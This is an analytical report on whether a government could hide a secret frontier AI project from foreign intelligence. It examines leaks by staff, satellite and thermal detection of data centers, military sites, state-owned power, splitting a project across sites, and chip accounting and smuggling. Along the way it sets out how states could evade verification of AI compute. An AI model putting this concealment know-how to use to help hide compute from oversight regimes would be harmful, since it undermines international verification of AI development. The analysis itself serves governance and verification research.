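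The closure was not permanent. In 2023, then CIA director William Burns said the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network, and in May 2025 it published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact. Chinese state media also report continued foreign recruitment. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024) describes foreign operations that China says it stopped in the year after the 2023 revision, including one by Britain's MI6. Liu presents them as proof that the law works, but they also show that foreign services were still finding people to recruit, and a list of failed operations doesn't show how many others succeeded.

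A treaty would give a rival further ways to reach people. *An International Agreement* would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who once worked on forbidden topics, but a researcher's own government could have someone in the room. This would protect the researcher from mistreatment but also discourage honest answers about a state project. The draft would also place American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, but they would be of little use against a project that its government has not declared. A rival can offer asylum and money without a treaty, but it then has to get the informant out of the country. Chinese law makes that difficult, because the state security ministry can bar a citizen from leaving if it thinks the person may harm national security once abroad.

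Classification does not stop interception and hacking, although it usually comes with better defences. A secret project can keep its computers off the internet, but it still has to bring in software, data and replacement parts, and an intruder can use any of these to get in. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection.

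Gladstone AI also worries about sensitive microphones that can pick up conversations from outside a building. Its interviewees recommended new sites far from cities, where an eavesdropper is easier to spot. However, moving several hundred AI researchers to a remote area would also make the project itself easier to notice.

A single successful intrusion can reveal a lot about AI development. Gladstone AI says a training method worth months of experiments can pass between experts in a ten-minute conversation, and a thief who copies a model's weights can test its capability directly.

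### How many people a secret project needs

At the research stage, an AI project may need so few people that it can stay secret more easily than a bomb programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. A handful of cleared scientists could do such work in an ordinary office. But the same paper reports that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale, so a project to build a frontier model must eventually run large experiments.

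The contributor lists that companies publish with their models give a better idea of the size of the research staff. *An International Agreement* counts 168 names for Kimi K2, 177 for Qwen3 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3, all Chinese models. It counts 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The head of an Amazon laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model.

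The research figures in the table follow these lists. The others are rough assumptions.

| Role | Project of 2024 size (10,000 H100e) | Project with a million H100e | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 150–200 | 500–1,100 | Purpose, and usually results |
| Data center operators | 30–60 | 300–600 | Location and equipment |
| Builders, for a year or two | 200–500 | 3,000–6,000 | Location |
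| Purchasing, finance and power supply | 20–50 | 100–300 | Quantities |
| Managers, guards and officials | 50–100 | 300–600 | Location; for some, purpose |
| **Total** | **450–910** | **4,200–8,600** | |

Researchers are thus a minority of the people who know something about the project. Builders make up most of the workforce at a large site, and a sponsor can hide the site's purpose from them but not its location. A government that already has halls could avoid much of the building work.

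Suppose that 250 people know the purpose of the smaller project and 1,250 know that of the larger one. The earlier example assumed a 10 per cent chance that insiders would expose a state project in a given year. For 250 people acting independently, this means that each has about a one in 2,400 chance of informing a rival that year. At the same individual rate, the larger project has a 41 per cent yearly chance of exposure. If compartments cut the number who know the smaller project's purpose from 250 to 50, its risk falls to about 2 per cent. The rates are invented, and people differ enormously in loyalty and opportunity, but the figures illustrate why a sponsor would accept slower research to keep the number of informed staff down.

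*An International Agreement* expects a determined intelligence community to notice large efforts with many researchers and chips, but is less confident about small ones. Automation could make large efforts harder to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need computing power but few human experts. The number of people who understand the work could then shrink to a few dozen, though the project would still involve builders, guards and an electricity supplier.

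### Why an American project would be hard to seal

Gladstone AI bases its doubts about American secrecy on more than 100 interviews, many of them anonymous. Its two authors say they were receiving updates on companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, and that leaks remain extremely common. Researchers at the leading companies often hire through friends and talk freely at social events. Many come from abroad, including from China, and Gladstone AI's interviewees say the Chinese government pressures people through relatives at home. If the project excluded foreign researchers, it would lose some of its best people. Gladstone AI therefore wants to expand an existing scheme that gives non-citizens limited access at national laboratories.

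The clearance system would also delay the start. Gladstone AI's interviewees consider top-secret vetting too slow and say that it neglects even public information about candidates. One expert said that it may miss a criminal record in one county if the person has moved. A government that wanted to begin quickly would have to admit people before checking them properly, or work without them until the checks were finished.

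These arguments are about companies before a government takes charge of them. But a classified project would recruit from the same companies, and its recruits would bring old colleagues and habits with them. Their departures would be easy to notice in a field where people know who works where.

China already has stronger controls over its citizens, but its research community is more public than its laws might suggest. The contributor lists for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi name several hundred people whom a foreign intelligence service could track. By contrast, *An International Agreement* found that Anthropic and xAI did not publish enough detail to count their technical contributors.

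### When researchers fall silent

A government that moves well-known scientists into secret work has to explain why they have stopped publishing, changed jobs or cancelled a conference trip. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency still collects scientific literature for its inspections, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes adapting this practice to AI.

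There are few enough AI researchers for a rival state to monitor. *An International Agreement* puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and *Verifying Restrictions* estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. A rival can follow many of them through papers, conference programmes and professional networking sites without asking their government. The draft treaty would add formal monitoring of employment. The precedent for this is a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

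When researchers stop publishing, it is a weaker sign of a secret program in AI than it was in nuclear physics, because companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons. If one researcher in ten stops publishing in an ordinary year, a laboratory with 200 published researchers would lose about 20. A loss of 40 would be very unusual if each had decided separately, but a single new company policy could stop all 200 from publishing at once. The sign is stronger if the researchers who stop worked for several employers and share a specialty, and if there is no trace of them taking new jobs.

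Travel limits raise the same difficulty. A cancelled trip alone doesn't identify someone as an AI researcher on a secret project, because the rules cover staff throughout the government and state-owned companies. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* explains that people with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and face restrictions on travel and new employment for a set period after they leave their posts. The South China Morning Post reported that the period also applies after retirement. Radio Free Asia (2024) quotes the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that they may not leave the country or take other work during this period.

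In early 2025 the press reported similar limits at private AI companies. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Gladstone AI relays reports that DeepSeek had required certain employees to hand in their passports because they knew trade secrets or perhaps state secrets. It also relays reports that local governments had called headhunters to warn them against approaching DeepSeek's staff. These accounts are more than a year and a half old, and practice may have changed.

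Gladstone AI treats the passport rule as a sign that Beijing has made superintelligence a national priority. The rule could equally be meant to keep rivals from hiring staff from DeepSeek, which had suddenly become famous and was not a secret project. Still, foreign intelligence services could learn from the reports which employees the authorities considered valuable. A government could avoid revealing this by also restricting thousands of researchers who know nothing important, but that might drive some of them abroad before the rule took effect.

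## Military sites and state-owned power supply

Secrecy law can keep a builder quiet, but it cannot hide the building, its power supply or its waste heat. A state sponsor can make these traces harder to interpret by putting the project on a military base and buying its power from a state-owned company. A rival can treat the three traces as one problem, because the power and cooling equipment covers much of the site and is easier for analysts to recognise than the hall that holds the computers.

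### What satellites can see

From above, an AI data center's main hall is a large flat-roofed box, so Epoch AI identifies these sites by the cooling equipment, backup generators and substations around the hall. Substations contain transformers that lower the voltage of the incoming supply. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how this equipment looks in images with half-metre resolution. Cooling towers are blocks topped with big round fans, backup generators are rows of container-sized boxes, and substations are grey lots full of steel frames. A big building with only trucks and loading bays at its edges is probably a warehouse. FAS drew these patterns mostly from American sites and warns that they vary. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, operators may put substations indoors because of the climate, so a building without a visible substation could still be a data center.

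Images are most useful during construction. FAS followed a 100-megawatt data center that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman. Workers had fenced off construction yards there by May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to estimate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. However, the construction yards could have been for almost anything, and FAS could interpret them only because Khazna later announced the project.

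FAS also examined a working site, the Colossus data center of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis. The site has three substations, and the local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about as large as the second, so FAS estimated that its capacity was also 150 megawatts. The utility's later statements broadly agreed. An estimate based on the cooling equipment gave a wider range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an expected capacity of 300 megawatts. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for only 15. But no picture could show how many chips were inside, what type they were or what they were computing. At a finished site, FAS found little sign of activity beyond parked vehicles.

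Thermal sensors can partly fill that gap, because a running data center gives off heat. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from orbit, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image that it says shows cooling systems and substations operating at a site in Texas. The analytics firm SynMax flew a thermal drone over a 50-megawatt unit that already had cooling equipment on its roof and found it uniformly cold, so the unit wasn't running yet. A foreign government can't fly a drone over another country's base, but it can take thermal images by satellite without permission. However, heat doesn't show what a site is used for, and the one in SatVu's image is a bitcoin mine.

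### How small a site satellites can find

In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested how well a classifier could find data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base their size thresholds largely on his results.

Cooling probably explains the break. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. They normally serve big buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A hall for 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers next to it looks out of place. At a tenth of that computing power, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers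 as a hospital or a supermarket.

| Size (H100e) | Approximate power | Outward signs | If the owner hides nothing | If the owner actively hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant and substation | Detectable | Hard to hide, though a rival can't be certain |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly detectable | A rival can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
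| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

The last column is much less certain than the one before it. Nobody in Clymer's sample was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment remains under-investigated. They also acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. Even a classifier that found every site in a sample of 30 could have a true miss rate of nearly 10 per cent. They don't give a false-alarm rate either, which matters a great deal when searching a country with many factories. However, intelligence agencies have better images than the public does and may be able to find smaller sites.

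The threshold is also effectively set in megawatts, so more computing power fits under it as chips improve. Google's data center in Omaha currently has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts in late 2028. That would cut the power per H100e by more than 60 per cent. A 10-megawatt site with chips that efficient could hold about 20,000 H100e, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume.

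FAS is more pessimistic than Clymer et al. and doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. Both views can be right, since Clymer's classifier judged images of preselected sites, whereas a rival has to choose where to look. FAS estimates that commercial images cost roughly 15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would therefore cost at least $144 million, and analysts would still have to examine the images. A cheaper method is to look for newly cleared land in the free but blurrier images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, as Epoch AI does for sites it already knows, and to buy sharp images only of those places. China builds so much that this would still leave a very long list of sites to check.

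### What military land adds

Soldiers can keep unauthorised people off a military base without arousing suspicion. A rival therefore can't rely on local photographers or curious neighbours for information, or bring instruments close to the site. Keeping instruments away matters most for underground sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of buried cooling machinery only from nearby, so they can confirm a suspected site but are no use for finding one. Even at close range, damping the vibration could defeat them.

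A secret data center is also harder to identify in satellite images if it is on a military base. Fences, deep digging and a private power supply would be unusual at a furniture warehouse, but they are normal at a base, where armies dig to store fuel and ammunition and to build command posts. These features are therefore weak evidence that a particular base contains a secret data center.

Underground halls hide the machines, but operators still have to bring the heat to the surface, where it leaves through vents or cooling towers, or in warm water. If 100,000 H100e draw 140 megawatts, in a year they would release enough heat to warm a cube of granite 600 metres on each side by 10 °C, and rock conducts heat far too slowly to spread it that widely. Construction is also visible. At Clymer's density, the computers alone need about 20,000 square metres of floor, so a hall five metres high requires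 removing 100,000 cubic metres of rock, not counting tunnels or machine rooms.

All this suggests that a base hides a project's purpose better than its existence, and Chinese military construction offers a fair amount of evidence for that. In 2021 researchers found what appeared to be three vast missile silo fields in the north of the country. Workers had put shelters over the individual construction sites, which hid the work inside but not the fields. When FAS published *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, China had neither confirmed nor denied that they were missile silos. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes a network of other military sites nearby, visible in satellite images. Near the field at Hami, these include three octagonal structures. One nuclear expert saw a "real possibility" that they served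 command and communications, but thought they might also be for maintenance and storage (Next Wave Wire, *Satellite Photos of China’s 'Military City' Stir Up Nuclear Speculation*, 2026).

Analysts can often narrow down a structure's purpose from its shape and setting. *China's Area 51 Is Undergoing A Massive Expansion* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that the dimensions of large new hangars at a remote Chinese flight-test base point to a particular type of aircraft. Eli Tirk of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, used similar reasoning to assess an unfamiliar kind of launcher at the Jilantai missile training area, as summarised in *У Китаї виявили секретний військовий об'єкт* by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). He estimated that the launch tubes were 6.4 to 11.8 metres deep, which would suit short- and medium-range missiles. He thought missile defence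 unlikely because the site belongs to the Rocket Force and has no suitable radar, but the images were not enough to determine the launcher's design.

The outside of a data center gives few clues about the work done inside. The US National Security Agency's Utah Data Center is on Camp Williams, a National Guard base. Journalists described its location and 65-megawatt power supply before it opened, but what its computers do is still secret.

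The evidence from bases has two problems. It includes only bases that somebody found, so it leaves out any that remain unnoticed. Detection can also come late. The main structures of the launcher in Tirk's 2026 report were nearly complete in images from December 2022. An intelligence service may have spotted them much earlier than the report, but an archived image gives no warning until an analyst looks at it and understands it.

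Another drawback of using a known base is that rivals already watch it. A new hall at a missile base will probably get more attention than the same hall among a hundred others in an industrial park. If the sponsor mainly wants to hide that the project exists, an ordinary civilian site may work better.

### The complex southwest of Beijing

The most discussed recent example is a huge construction site about 30 kilometres southwest of central Beijing. The Financial Times brought it to wide attention on 30 January 2025 in *China builds huge wartime military command centre in Beijing* (Sevastopulo, Leahy and colleagues). The report drew on satellite images and current and former US intelligence officials, who thought the deep holes would hold bunkers for China's leaders. Main construction had apparently begun in mid-2024, so the site's existence stayed secret for about seven months at most, and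 American intelligence may well have known of it sooner.

The newspaper's main imagery analyst, Renny Babiarz, formerly of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, counted more than 100 cranes and saw signs of several possible underground facilities, possibly linked by passages. He cautioned that a fuller assessment of the construction would take "additional data and information", according to Taiwan News. There was less evidence from the ground. Global Construction Review reported that signs forbade drones and photography and that a guard refused to discuss the project. China's embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

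A former intelligence official thought the size and partly buried design suggested a replacement for the Western Hills complex, China's Cold War command bunker. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher in Taipei, agreed that the site was too big for an ordinary camp or military school, but thought it might be for an administrative body or a large training center. Next Wave Wire (2026), which relays his view, adds that Business Insider's images from February and March 2025 showed no overt military activity. Most reports give the area as 1,500 acres, or about six square kilometres. Xataka On's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China’s Military Ambitions* gives 3,700 acres, which appears to come from misreading 1,500 acres as 1,500 hectares.

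The newest published images come from 2026. *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين* (Al Jazeera, 2026) compares a picture from January 2023, when the area had villages and fields, with one from May 2026, when large concrete buildings stood around broad squares. Pictures from January to April show markedly fewer cranes by April and progress on the roofs of the central blocks, which is closing off outsiders' best view of the interiors.

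None of these reports mentions AI computing, so Webster's suggestion of a hidden data center campus remains speculation. The published images don't contradict it, but they offer it little support, because bunkers for the high command and for computers would both need excavation, guards and electricity.

A rival could test the idea better by counting the complex's cooling units and transformers. Finding some would prove little, since a command post also has computers to cool, but their total capacity would limit how much computing the complex could run. If it could shed only 20 megawatts of heat, it could run no more than about 20,000 H100e with chips like those in today's large American sites. This limit holds only if the rival has found all the heat outlets, including any that release heat underground or into water. No such count of the Beijing complex appears to be public.

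### What a state power company can keep quiet

A power company knows which large customers asked for a connection, how many megawatts they wanted and how their demand changes from hour to hour. Demand from data centers is unusually steady because the machines run through the night. In Memphis, the utility published a labelled picture of the Colossus substations and later explained to residents how much power each supplied. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run most of China's network, and a government that owns the grid can tell its operators to publish nothing about a customer.

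Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, doubts that outsiders would notice even a gigawatt data center in China. In *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, a 2024 podcast interview, he argued that the country has so many energy-intensive factories that a gigawatt is negligible by comparison. He suggested that China could close a giant aluminium smelter, put AI computers in its place and let other smelters make up the lost metal.

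The arithmetic supports him at the national scale. At the efficiency of today's large American sites, 100,000 H100e draw between 100 and 190 megawatts including cooling, and 140 is a reasonable middle value. Less efficient chips would need more. An aluminium smelter uses roughly 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, give or take half a megawatt-hour, so one that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 770 megawatts continuously. China as a whole uses a little over 10 billion megawatt-hours a year.

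| Load | Average power (MW) | Share of China's electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 140 | 0.01% |
| Aluminium smelter, 500,000 tonnes a year | 770 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 1,400 | 0.12% |

If China's electricity consumption grows by 5 per cent a year, the increase is enough to power another 100,000 H100e roughly every day. No one could find a project of that size in national statistics, even accurate ones. The power connection of a single medium-sized smelter could supply between 400,000 and 750,000 H100e.

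Replacing a smelter with a data center, as Patel proposes, would be harder to hide than his remark suggests. A smelter needs nearly two tonnes of alumina, its raw material, for each tonne of metal, so a 500,000-tonne plant takes in about 2,600 tonnes a day by ship or rail. Those deliveries would stop, the long halls where the metal forms at more than 900 °C would cool down, and rows of chillers would appear, which a smelter doesn't need. The smelter Patel had in mind draws more than 5 gigawatts, enough to make over three million tonnes of aluminium a year. If other plants replaced that metal, they would need another 5 gigawatts, and their expansion would also be visible. These changes would give an analyst a reason to look closely, though they wouldn't prove that the old site housed AI. Building a data center beside a working smelter would cause less disturbance, but it would still require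 cooling equipment and additional power.

The sponsor can also avoid the public grid by using a captive power plant, one that supplies a single customer directly. Many Chinese smelters already have one. Koopmanschap and Barten think off-grid generation makes it relatively easy to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators could make the practice look normal. A captive plant keeps the project out of the grid company's records, so hackers or informants there would find nothing, but the plant itself is conspicuous. A coal-fired station burns about 1,000 tonnes of coal a day to supply 140 megawatts. Gas turbines need a pipeline and have exhaust stacks, which allowed campaigners in Memphis to count the turbines there from the air.

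Keeping meter readings secret therefore protects the project mainly against analysts who don't know where to look. Once a rival suspects a site, it can roughly estimate the capacity from the transformers and cooling units, without data from the power company. It still can't determine the hourly demand, because a half-empty hall and a full one can have the same transformers, and thermal images show only occasionally how heavily the machines are being used.

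This kind of secrecy is harder to arrange in the United States, where power comes from many separate utilities and regulators often hold public proceedings on new lines and power stations. The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A rival looking for a secret American data center could use this list to rule out other heavy users of electricity, but a rival searching in China would have to compile such a list itself.

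### Splitting a project over several sites

If a 100-megawatt site is too conspicuous, the sponsor can build several smaller ones. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, says data centers below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract reports and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A country with many ordinary data centers of that size has plenty of places where another would not stand out.

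But each additional site gives rivals another chance to discover the project. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that satellites have a 30 per cent yearly chance of exposing a state project at one large site. If the sponsor divides the project among ten sites, and the chance of discovery at each is independent of the others, the project is safer only if the yearly risk at each site is below 3.5 per cent. With a hundred sites, it must be below 0.36 per cent. Splitting therefore helps only if the visible traces of each site shrink faster than the number of sites grows.

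Koopmanschap and Barten's thresholds suggest that splitting a data centre into smaller sites helps hide it only if each site draws less than 10 megawatts. Ten sites of 10,000 H100e would each still need the distinctive cooling equipment that Clymer's classifier could recognise, so the sponsor might have ten detectable buildings instead of one. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100e would look much more like hospitals and supermarkets, but each would need its own power connection, guards and someone to repair the machines.

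Splitting computing power across several sites also increases the number of staff. On the rough estimates in the previous section, a site with a hundred times the computing power needs only about ten times as many operators. One site of 100,000 H100e would therefore need 95 to 190 operators, while ten sites of 10,000 H100e each would need 300 to 600 in total, and every operator would know the location of the site where they work.

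Sites that train one model together also have to exchange data. In a single building, the traffic that distinguishes a large training run stays on internal cables, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to see nothing. Spreading the run over several cities moves some of that traffic onto long-distance lines. For a model with a trillion weights, each full exchange of updates is about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, though engineers can compress the updates or send them less often. A state telephone company can hide the content by providing private lines and encryption, but an intruder in the network could still see how much data was moving and between which places.

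A government that spreads a project across a hundred small data centers will probably use one standard design and a few contractors, because a hundred different designs would be slow and expensive. A rival that identifies one site would then know what the others look like and which firms to investigate. Even if the rival can't trace the other sites, finding one reveals that the project exists, though it accounts for only 1 per cent of the project's computing power. Dispersal is therefore more useful for hiding a project's size than for hiding its existence.

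## State-controlled chip plants and chip imports

A sponsor that spreads its project over a hundred small buildings still needs as many chips as before. Chip accounting takes advantage of this by working out a balance:

hidden chips = domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips − chips whose use is known

The rival should also subtract chips that have failed or left the country, or it will wrongly attribute them to a secret project. No single organisation has the figures for all four terms, and a host state can withhold much more about some terms than others. The table uses China as the example, and all the estimates in it come from Epoch AI.

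| Term | Evidence held abroad | Evidence the host controls | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | Sales of foreign tools and memory; dismantled chips | Production and delivery records | Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025 |
| Legal imports | Sellers' accounts, export licences | Import records, delivery addresses | Nvidia's H20: 220,000 H100e up to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | Indictments, suppliers' audits | Police files, access to the resale market | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025 |
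| Chips whose use is known | Satellite images, foreign owners' records | Chinese operators' records | Worldwide: owner known for 78%, location for 15% |

Legal imports are the easiest part of a country's chip supply to check, because the seller keeps records and answers to its own government. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export rules, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before Washington required a licence for it in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. Both governments have thus pushed Chinese buyers away from the best-documented source of chips and towards domestic plants and smugglers.

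### Chips with a known owner

Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide to the companies that own them, Koopmanschap and Barten report. It located only about three million chips, or 15 per cent of the total, but it looked only for large sites. It attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

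The limit covers only the chips in Epoch AI's count, so any chips the count missed would raise it. It also treats a chip as accounted for once its owner is known, although more than 12 million chips have a known owner but no known location. If the owner takes orders from the government, knowing who owns the chips doesn't show what they are used for.

### The smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval), with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The interval is 1.31 million H100e wide, about thirteen times the size of a 100,000-H100e cluster. Even if a rival knew the other three terms exactly, it couldn't tell from the balance whether such a cluster existed.

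Epoch AI made two estimates, one from each end of the smuggling route. For the export end, it used indictments and press investigations to build a database of alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100e remained after the reductions, a rate of 60 per cent would imply a true total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI's median rate is about 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the upper end of its range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note. This method yields a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

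To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each sells. It used 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, and generally assumed that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so it added a share for chips bought without them. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, and the upper end is 2.3 million.

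The final range is the average of the two estimates, which makes it narrower than either. The narrower range is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but both estimates depend on what journalists and prosecutors found. Earlier estimates also offer little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Each figure lies within Epoch AI's range for the same period, but ChinaTalk started from the think tank's estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the model behind it.

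A state buyer would probably be harder to detect than the smugglers in these models. Reselling banned chips is legal in China, and dealers advertise to find customers, so reporters can call them and ask about prices. A secret government project could order through its own front companies and avoid that market. It would still have to get the chips out of a foreign supply chain, where the host can't control the evidence. For example, in Epoch AI's largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a company that sent them on to China.

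Another case shows that a supplier can help account for chips. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100e in computing power, which could fill a large hidden data center. Nobody has established where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows that none went to China. Nvidia could make the count only because the sites were outside China and Megaspeed let it inspect them.

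Many smuggled chips probably go to ordinary companies that want to train or run commercial models. But smuggling on this scale makes it much harder for a rival to notice another 100,000 chips.

### What Chinese plants produce

To make an AI chip, a plant prints circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. Another plant packages one or more working dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory dies that feed data to the processor very quickly. Huawei designs China's most widely used domestic AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, which is partly state-owned, makes most of their processor dies.

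The available forecasts of Huawei's output differ a good deal, partly because they count different things.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) | Model of memory supplies |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips | Deliberately high assumptions |
| Gulf News | No figure | Up to 1.6 million dies | People familiar with Huawei's plans |

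Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* counts dies, including some Huawei already had in stock. The main Ascend chips contain two dies each, so its 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips, little more than half of Epoch AI's figure. The Council on Foreign Relations used generous assumptions to show that Huawei would still trail Nvidia, and described its figure of 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI has since made 800,000 its central estimate for 2025, so outsiders may have missed half of Huawei's output while Huawei was selling the chips openly.

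Other Chinese designers add to the total. Cambricon wants to deliver more than three times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, though low yields and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory may prevent it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is a large source of uncertainty, and a state can easily keep it secret. A plant that raises its yield from 30 to 40 per cent makes a third more chips from the same number of wafers. Even a rival that knew exactly how much silicon the plant had bought would miss the increase.

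Processor dies would also be easy to set aside. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the size used in Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. The chip performs about half as many operations a second as an H100, so 100,000 H100e would take almost 200,000 of them. If 30 per cent of the dies work and a fifth of the finished packages fail, SMIC would need to set aside just under 1,000 wafers a month for a year. That is less than 2 per cent of its 2026 capacity, well within the margin of error of outsiders' estimates.

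Memory is a tighter constraint. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei will get enough Chinese-made HBM in 2026 for only about 240,000 chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would use more than four fifths of it. The rest of Huawei's 2026 output relies on other kinds of memory:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, available from Chinese plants | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
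| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Even the 240,000 may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, reportedly has a version in early trial production but lists no HBM project in its share prospectus. Huawei says it designed the HBM it uses but doesn't name the manufacturer.

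The shortage also raises prices, which customers can report. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei increased the quoted price of the 950 model with fast memory by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, to more than $37,000. A government that took most of these chips would leave other buyers waiting, and some would complain. But memory is scarce worldwide, so a high price or a late delivery is only weak evidence of a secret buyer.

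A sponsor could avoid the HBM shortage by using the 750,000 chips with slower memory. Huawei built these chips mainly for reading users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed, and they would probably train a large model inefficiently. Huawei's software also makes training harder. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. A sponsor may therefore find domestic chips the hardest to train on, even if they are the easiest to acquire secretly.

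### The secret lithography project

The most important chipmaking tool China lacks is an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed in December 2025 that a Chinese team had secretly built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype is a state project within the chip supply chain, so it offers some evidence of how well such secrecy works.

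The security measures resembled those of a weapons programme. Former ASML engineers worked under false names with matching identity cards, even though some of them recognised each other. Their employers told them that nobody outside the compound could know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, kept its teams apart so that they didn't know about each other's work. Many of its staff slept on site during the week, and those with the most sensitive tasks had limited phone access. Intermediary companies sometimes bought parts to hide the customer's identity from the seller.

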